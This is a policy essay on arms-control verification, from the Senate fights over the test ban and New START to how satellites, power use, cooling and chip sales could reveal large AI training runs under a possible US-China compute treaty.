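The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, so its verification was easy to criticize. Some explosions will always be too small for the sensors to detect, and a country could also muffle the seismic waves by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity.

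The Clinton administration replied that the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, together with American intelligence, would detect tests large enough to threaten American security. But shortly before the vote, news outlets reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. Both claims could be true only if small tests did not matter much, and senators disagreed about whether they did.

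They also disagreed about the American arsenal. The treaty would permanently stop the United States from testing, so the government would have to rely on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to keep its warheads reliable. Better monitoring of Russia could not resolve that worry. Some opponents objected to arms control more generally. Six days before the vote, Spring (1999) argued in the paper *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the history of arms control showed how overambitious agreements could backfire.

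The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it. The debate had been short, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, which suggests many who voted no would have preferred not to decide.

The dispute has continued despite better sensors. *Proceedings December 2025* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, cites a November 2025 news report in which the CIA's director and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported Trump's claim that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons.

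### New START, 2010

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. START I had expired in December 2009, so American inspectors had no access to Russian missile bases while the Senate considered the new treaty.

Opponents complained that New START allowed fewer inspections than START I and ended the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had read the secret intelligence assessment and said that the United States could not reliably verify the limit on warheads. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, replied that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way, partly because American forces could survive an attack even if Russia broke the limits. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective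 the country was better off with the treaty.

Bond asked whether inspectors could confirm a number, while Gates asked whether a wrong number would endanger the United States. Greg Thielmann, an arms control analyst whom Russ Wellen quotes in *Wellen and Ford*, argued along the same lines as Gates. He said START I's elaborate checks had suited a Soviet Union that controlled the resources of 15 republics, and that Russia was a much weaker opponent.

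The Moscow Treaty of 2002 also limited American and Russian warheads but had no verification provisions of its own, and the Senate approved it 95 to 0. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported New START, complained that many Republican senators were now applying a very different standard. Part of the difference was reasonable, since START I's inspections were still running in 2002 and relations with Russia had since worsened. But it is hard to see how someone could accept a treaty with no checks of its own and then consider 18 inspections a year a decisive flaw in New START. A HuffPost article also pointed out that some of the verification objections to New START contradicted each other.

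The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, with twice as many Republicans voting against it as for it. To help win votes, the administration also had to promise large sums for modernising American nuclear forces, which did not improve verification.

### Is adequacy a political judgement?

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks disputes like these are mainly political. Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that how much verification a country needs depends on beliefs that monitoring cannot test, such as how useful nuclear weapons are and what the other government wants. In her view, opponents often use technical claims that nobody can disprove to justify a position they hold for other reasons. She thinks supporters are mistaken to treat the dispute as purely technical, because better technical answers do not address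 the real objection.

Gallagher applies this to the last two votes. In 1999, she writes, some Republicans opposed the test ban for partisan reasons, and others privately wanted the United States to be free to test again. In 2010, in her account, some Republicans wanted to block an Obama initiative, and more of them than before thought legal limits on American weapons did more harm than good. Gallagher had a stake in the first dispute. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nancy W. Gallagher*, she ran the government's test ban task force and worked to build support for ratification. Her claims about private motives are also hard to check.

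The idea does not depend on those claims, though. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates it with the test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a figure scientists had derived. Daley, who runs AI policy at a Canadian university and applies Gallagher's work to AI, adds that technical evidence still limits what people can reasonably claim, since instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks.

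Daley's version fits the record better than the claim that verification is only a pretext. The measurements at Semipalatinsk changed the American government's position, and Glenn objected because of a particular loss of equipment. But those were unusually specific doubts, and new evidence could do much less to persuade a senator who thought any limit on American weapons was a mistake.

An attempt to measure the strength of verification supports the same conclusion. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The scores reflect how many ways each agreement provides for checking compliance, how deeply inspectors can look, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. They give less weight to the independence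 of inspectors and provisions for national technical means.

Agreements on high-risk weapons score only about 14 points higher for verification, on average, than agreements on low-risk ones, and there are striking exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other, scores 36. START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54) score highest. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to insist on strict checks.

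This evidence is only suggestive. The work came out of a two-day research event, the team chose the weights itself, and nobody measured the political conditions separately. Some of the scoring is also odd. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17, although it gives observers the right to go anywhere in Antarctica at any time.

Still, stronger verification has not always meant an easier Senate vote. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention, which had weak verification, by 90 votes to 0 in 1974, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding the programme it had promised to end. New START had some of the strongest verification of any agreement, but 26 senators voted against it.

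### An AI deal in the Senate and outside it

Supporters of an AI treaty with partial verification would have to admit that it might miss some violations, which would give opponents a ready-made objection. Daley lists some questions senators could ask about a compute threshold. How large a secret training run must the United States be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability? What if a developer splits the run between several sites? Some of these questions would reveal real defects while others would be attempts to kill the treaty, and it can be impossible to distinguish them by their wording.

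Daley recommends testing the answers before anyone takes a firm position. Scientists would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to try and publish how often monitors detected them, keeping the methods secret where necessary. The United States could begin without China by having one American team try to hide a large computing project from another. Such tests would help with a doubt like Glenn's, but they would probably not persuade a senator who believed that any restraint would give China the lead.

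Meeting every Senate objection could also ruin the deal. Gallagher describes a double bind in which other countries would refuse the terms that would satisfy the Senate. If senators demanded inspectors in Chinese data centres, China would presumably want the same access to American ones, and some of the same senators might then object. Senators might also demand things unrelated to verification in return for their votes, as they did in 2010. They might, for example, insist on permanent export controls, which China would be unlikely to welcome.

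The loss of the Iranian posts suggests that a treaty should not depend on one source of intelligence. A defection, leak or change of government could remove that source during the debate.

A president could avoid a Senate fight with an executive agreement, though the next president could drop it. That might be enough for an exchange of warnings or test results. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had strong verification, scoring 49 on Wan and colleagues' scale, not far behind the INF Treaty. But President Obama never submitted it as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. China would have reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would survive the next election.

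Limits on AI would also be harder for a president to carry out than SALT's limits, because private companies own most American frontier models. Under SALT, each government owned its missiles, so a president could comply by giving orders to the armed forces. A president might find some existing power to restrict AI companies, but they could challenge it in court, and a lasting cap on training would probably require a new law.

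The joint resolution of 1972 may therefore be the most useful precedent. It suited a narrow agreement that expired after five years, so senators had less to fear from a mistake than they would have with a permanent ban. A similar measure for AI would in practice need 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67, plus a majority in the House, and Congress could bind American companies to the limits in the same bill.

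## Why some activities can be watched from outside and others cannot

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos but could not distinguish a biological weapons plant from a vaccine factory. A government that cannot see enough from outside can ask to inspect sites in person, but rivals seldom agree. Their reasons for refusing help explain when monitoring from outside is enough.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

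Two rivals in an arms race would both save money if they kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they rarely do so because inspections would reveal more than whether each side is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government that means to comply could prove it by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

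A deal must reveal enough for the watching side to detect cheating, but not so much that the watching side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency and security requirements.

How much monitoring the transparency requirement demands depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of their model, which ignores the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

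[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

On the right, *k* is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed. On the left, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit of the deal to both sides, and so the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance.

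As an invented example, suppose *S* is 5, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. The chance of detection must then be at least about 33% if *G* is 30, and at least about 78% if *G* is 50. A bigger prize for cheating requires better monitoring, but the monitoring doesn't have to be perfect.

The model assumes that a successful cheater soon reveals its new weapon to bargain with it. That is less certain for AI, since a government might prefer to use a powerful system in secret.

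The model also complicates the case for total bans, which make cheating easier to recognise but also more rewarding. Perry pointed out that if mobile missiles are banned, any sighting proves a violation. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden weapon matters more when the other side has none.

If a state's own intelligence meets the transparency requirement, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no access. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors or other cooperation. An open deal is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to satisfy one side without endangering the other. Remote monitoring can therefore allow a deal that inspection would prevent.

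Governments agreed to limit their navies in the treaties of 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The same governments failed to limit their air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept watch on it. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

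Iraq shows how an open deal can fail even when the inspected state has stopped cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors to a data centre would be ambiguous in the same way.

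Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off by narrowing what inspectors see. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The final treaty allowed much more selective inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that checked the size of the second stage without opening the missile's canister. But the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

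Coe and Vaynman go too far when they treat domestic opposition to arms control as mainly a product of this trade-off. Some senators' doubts about untested warheads, and Nixon's apparent wish to keep MIRVs, had little to do with monitoring. Adequate and tolerable monitoring makes a deal possible, but governments must also want one. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to a New Books Network summary, her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

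### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the severity of the trade-off to two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how countries produce it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

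Low distinguishability means the watching side needs more information. High integration makes that information more dangerous to give, because an inspector checking one activity will see many others.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies on both features. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear technology has few other uses. Governments accepted inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Ships have many uses, but a battleship doesn't look like a freighter, so intelligence was enough to monitor limits on battleships. For technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology, they found almost no agreements. This "dead zone", as they call it, contains only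 five cases, which they classified themselves, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Whether a technology can be watched from outside can also change over time. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. Eight years later SALT I succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites and a switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise a change in the rockets themselves. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962, but Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so they were hard to tell apart. By the late 1960s the missiles were going into silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known pads.

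Both changes probably helped. But the 1964 freeze would also have locked the Soviets into an inferior position, so its failure is a poor test of either explanation.

By the 1970s, satellites had become harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe blame this for the failure of three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons. Part of their evidence is the Reagan administration's claim that a full ban would be unverifiable, but Krass gave reasons to doubt that claim.

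### Silos, mobile missiles, laboratories and data centres

The two features leave out whether an observer can find the object in the first place. The table adds this.

| | Can outsiders find it? | Can they tell what it is for? | What else might an inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes | Usually | Little outside the missile force |
| Mobile missile | Often not | Usually, once they find it | Secrets of other missiles and bases |
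| Biological laboratory | Often | No | Medical, commercial and defence secrets |
| Large AI data centre | Usually | Only in part | Commercial, intelligence and military secrets |

Missile silos suited a deal without inspectors because they stay in place and are clearly weapons. Mobile missiles are just as clearly weapons, but they can move at night, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors. It is easier to find a biological laboratory than to tell what it is for, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

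Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the software, and expect armed forces and companies to use it for almost everything. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, but a rival would then discover a violation only after it had done harm.

The National Institute for Public Policy also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries compete for its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. But governments can count the chips and chip factories among those inputs.

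The dead zone conclusion also applies mainly to deals that limit *military* AI. A cap on all training above a compute threshold, whatever its purpose, would not require anyone to distinguish military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A training cap would also sacrifice civilian benefits, with greater losses at lower thresholds.

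Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily it can be watched from outside. A large cluster of chips is visible and depends on a concentrated supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives detectability as one reason to monitor AI through its hardware. But the same cluster may serve ordinary customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An observer who has found the cluster would still have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training and inference, often on the same chips.

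Daley's placement seems right. A data centre is nearly as easy to find as a silo, but the work inside is nearly as hard to interpret as a laboratory's. This favours closed deals on how much computing capacity a country builds. Verifying limits on what the chips compute would probably require access to the buildings, which would expose many secrets because so many other activities take place there.

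*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, applies both theories and is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general. It is more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, even if the trade-off is far from ideal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a deal can work if both governments see enough benefit in it, because even a modest chance of losing a large *S* is a deterrent. Daley warns that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would have little incentive to accept monitoring.

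### How better sensors could make a deal harder

Daley tests his argument on a deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a threshold and let monitors check it, with no cap on the runs. Monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

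A government that fears such spying restricts access. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley thinks AI will accelerate this feedback loop. Software that can find an undeclared training run in a mass of data can also find things that nobody agreed to disclose. A series of routine reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what future software could extract from the data it hands over today. Vaynman (2021) had already raised the underlying worry in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, arguing that technology which improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier.

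Daley does not show the whole loop in any past negotiation, and some Cold War sensors had the opposite effect. The X-ray scanner made inspection at the Soviet missile factory tolerable, and the cable measurement at Semipalatinsk removed a doubt about Soviet nuclear tests. Each measured one narrow thing, and the loop is more plausible for tools that collect a great deal and let analysts decide later what to look for. The loop would also stop if a government accepted the remaining doubt, as the "adequate" standard calls for.

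### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should report whether a site is complying without revealing its other secrets, and the inspected side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much secret information could leak through repeated queries or when the answers are combined with other data.

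Some designs for verifying AI computation already exist on paper. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that developers could quickly add to existing data centres. The working paper describes network taps, an auditing environment that repeats computations to check them, and controls on what information leaves. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. An article in Lawfare describes a cryptographic approach in which a state runs agreed code on its private data and proves the result without showing the data. The proof would not cover any data centre the state had not declared.

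*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) takes the most optimistic view, concluding that suitable preparation could make secrecy concerns no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. Daley is more cautious. He cites research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, and that physical inspections can often substitute for them. But inspections bring back the exposure that filtering is meant to avoid.

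Filters are also limited in what they can report. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could identify a missile type by the neutrons it gave off, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable test that would reveal an AI system's harmful effects in advance. A filtered channel might confirm the size of a training run without showing whether the resulting model was dangerous.

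Filtering does very little for monitoring by intelligence services, because it needs equipment that both sides have agreed on, and no intelligence service will let a target audit the service's satellite pictures or intercepts. Daley concedes that such safeguards cannot control what these services infer from other sources.

Signing a closed deal would expose few additional secrets, because each country will probably watch the other's data centres with or without an agreement. A deal that also restricted concealment, as SALT I did, could expose more. But a government that fears better sensors may still hide more, as the Soviets did when they encrypted data from their missile tests, and the resulting doubt may lead its rival to demand inspectors.

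Filtering would be most useful in a mixed deal, in which satellites locate a data centre and equipment inside it reports the answer to one question about its work. An intelligence service could still combine that answer with what it knew about the site's electricity, staff and chip purchases, so better sources would let it learn more from each answer. The host could protect itself by moving military and intelligence work to buildings that the equipment did not cover, but those buildings would then be an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

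## The signs that large AI computing leaves: buildings, power and chips

Premise 3 requires that outsiders be able to detect a forbidden training run, which depends mainly on the size of the run. Training takes chips, the chips use electricity, and the electricity turns into heat that has to leave the building. All of these grow with the size of the run, so a government can estimate what to look for.

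### How much hardware a large run needs

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days on Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts still use as a yardstick. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart equate 6 MW with about 5,500 American homes, so 45 MW would supply roughly 41,000.

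A run ten times larger needs ten times the chips and power. Newer chips also change the figures. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 times. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* gives the power draw of complete systems as about 145 kilowatts for 72 B200s and 559 kilowatts for 384 910Cs. Adding a fifth for cooling brings this to about 2.4 kilowatts per B200 and 1.75 per 910C.

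| Size of a 90-day run | H100 | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 1,300 chips, 3 MW | 4,200 chips, 7 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 13,000 chips, 31 MW | 42,000 chips, 74 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 130,000 chips, 310 MW | 420,000 chips, 740 MW |

These figures assume a 90-day run. Spreading the run over a year would cut the chips and power needed to about a quarter. The speeds above are also for 16-bit arithmetic. Most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and chips process those about twice as fast. With both savings, a cheater could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year on about 1,600 B200s and 4 MW. A slow run of that size could therefore fit into an ordinary data centre, whereas a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes one of the world's larger ones. The compute needed to reach a given level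 of capability is also falling.

### Buildings and cooling

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to monitor AI without the other side's permission. Four concern physical signs: satellite and aerial pictures, energy use, customs records and financial transactions. The fifth is whistleblowers. At the time, these were mostly possibilities. Later that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures would show little about how many chips a building held, which type they were or how much power they used. Epoch AI now keeps a public database of AI data centres that relies heavily on satellite pictures.

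Chips sit indoors, so analysts look for the outdoor equipment that supports them. Epoch AI looks for cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can have the same big flat roof, but it has lorries and loading bays along its edges instead of this equipment. The features vary between countries; in China, for example, the substation is often inside a building.

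Cooling is the most useful feature because it limits how much power the chips can use without overheating. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from things like the number and width of its fans. The estimate for a building is then

computing power in MW = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the flow of cooling water, which works out at about 212 MW.

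The method is usually less exact than that. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but it tested its model partly on sites it had also used to tune it, so the real error may be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also ruin an estimate. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the estimated range was about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a stated 300 megawatts.

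Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases, and only then looks at pictures. For example, it read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, which narrowed the search to a much smaller area than China. It quickly recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It doesn't try to list every small site, so a government that did would presumably cover more. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without a tip about where they are.

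None of these companies was trying to hide, either. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a cheater could put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Amazon's standard design already has no obvious fans outside, and it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

Satellite images are better for tracking construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against images and found that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement. The steelwork did not near completion until August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of chips the building is meant to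 hold.

### What outsiders worked out about Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI based the estimate on commercial satellite pictures and public documents.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one roof had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the one beside it had no visible cooling at all. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone because modern AI servers, which tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, would need more cooling. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, and the cooling model put their combined capacity at 286 MW.

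To find out whether the four buildings were running, the analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured ghost images that moving fan blades leave in satellite pictures. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation, and the analysts expected the fourth to start by December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then reduces the capacity to about 76% of the cooling estimate, which leaves 170 MW for the three working buildings. The 76% was the reported share of racks in use in the area. It came from a published report because satellite images can't show whether a rack is empty.

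Cottier and Bye then guessed which chips the buildings held by assuming that each was filled with whatever Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which seemed plausible. But the check relied on the same sales estimates that had supplied the chip types, so it would expose only a very large error.

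The top of the range is nearly four times the bottom, but the estimate is still good enough for some purposes. At 40% use, 36,000 H100s could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 141,000 could do about 4.4 × 10²⁶. Either way, the site could carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could put Horinger on a list of places to watch. But if an agreement capped each site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an outsider couldn't tell from this estimate whether Huawei was complying.

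Much of the uncertainty in estimating a site's computing capacity from its power use comes from not knowing which chips it has. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. Google's Omaha site uses about 1.2, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that it will average about 0.44 in 2028, once newer chips arrive. So a 100 MW site could have the computing capacity of about 48,000, 84,000 or 230,000 H100s, depending on its chips.

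Huawei and the local authorities also made the job easier. An official ceremony marked the start of land clearing in October 2023, Huawei's documents described the type of server, and a local government announced when the fourth building had passed its completion filing. A secret site would offer none of this, though an intelligence agency would have better satellites, and perhaps intercepted messages, to make up for it.

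### Heat and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a 45 MW site must shed about 45 MW of heat. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared pictures particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Civilian sensors are only now becoming sharp enough to test this. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show useful detail on buildings. Heat could show whether a finished building is in use, which ordinary pictures show only indirectly. But factories, power stations and ordinary data centres also give off heat.

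The electricity supply is easier to interpret. At the Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility said one new substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation that later appeared in pictures looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would supply another 150 MW, which the utility's plans confirmed. However, a substation's size indicates how much power it can deliver, and the owner may use much less. A substation beside a data centre may also serve somebody else.

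Memphis also provides a small example of checking compliance from the air. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a flight over the site in April 2025 found 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. Satellite pictures from October showed 12, within the limit of 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then. Turbines stand outdoors, so they can be counted from the air, as silos can, and the permit set a number to compare the count with.

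A government could also search a rival's whole electricity grid for power going to places with no known use for it. Wasil and colleagues point to economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that even rough electricity data could help expose a country's undeclared data centres. The data would reveal very little about what those centres were computing.

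Large sites are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. A load of 450 MW would be hard to explain away, but Scher and Thiergart think a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, is too small to detect this way. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, any of which could house such a cluster. They also note that a single American naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts or more, so a determined state could run a hidden site without using the public grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could more simply build the data centre inside a power plant.

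China's size makes the search harder. Since 2011, it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The 74 MW that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need on Huawei's chips is too small to show up in national totals. An analyst would need data for a province or a single power line, and China would probably keep that data secret.

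### Chip sales, customs records and money

Counting chips as they leave the factory avoids the need to find buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this method for an agreement between rivals, since a state could hide several small clusters and connect them for one training run. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to be a concern. According to the United Nations brief on verification, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

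An analyst can add up the chips a country has made or imported, subtract those in known data centres, and ask where the rest are. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 910Bs, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye used. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 42,000 910Cs, less than 5% of those sold. Chips break, wait in warehouses and go to small customers nobody tracks, so a gap of 5% would not stand out. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need nearly half of the 910Cs, and analysts would probably notice a gap that large.

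Customs records can show how many chips entered a country and sometimes which region they went to. Wasil and colleagues would look for a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres could use. Ordinary commercial demand can produce a similar surge, and smuggled chips don't appear in the records.

Even small leaks from a large legal chip trade would matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China's own factories could not match that much computing power until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes at about the same speed as an H100, so 1% of such a shipment, 30,000 chips, would be almost enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Although the seller would know exactly how many chips it had sold, it might not know where those 30,000 went.

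ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" rule to know how China is using compute. The rule would require companies to record who gets their chips or computing power. The United Nations brief warns that a developer can avoid checks on chip shipments by renting data centre capacity in another country.

Financial records are probably the weakest of these signs. At $30 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, a 45 MW site would cost about $1.4 billion. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with transactions that look like money laundering. But they concede that a buyer could use shell companies. Chinese state banks would also have little reason to report a secret government project to the US government, and the same purchases could be for an ordinary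 cloud business.

### When China makes its own chips

This bookkeeping works best when a country buys its chips abroad. In its CloudMatrix article, SemiAnalysis called it a common misconception that Huawei's 910C was made in China. But Epoch AI describes a shift from chips made by TSMC to chips made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. As this shift continues, foreign companies' sales and customs records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips.

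Chip factories are large and stay in place, so satellites can find them and outsiders can estimate what they produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into chips) by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 wafers a month. But the same machines can make phone processors, and satellite images don't show how SMIC divides its production between the two. An analyst could know the capacity fairly well and still misjudge the number of AI chips by hundreds of thousands.

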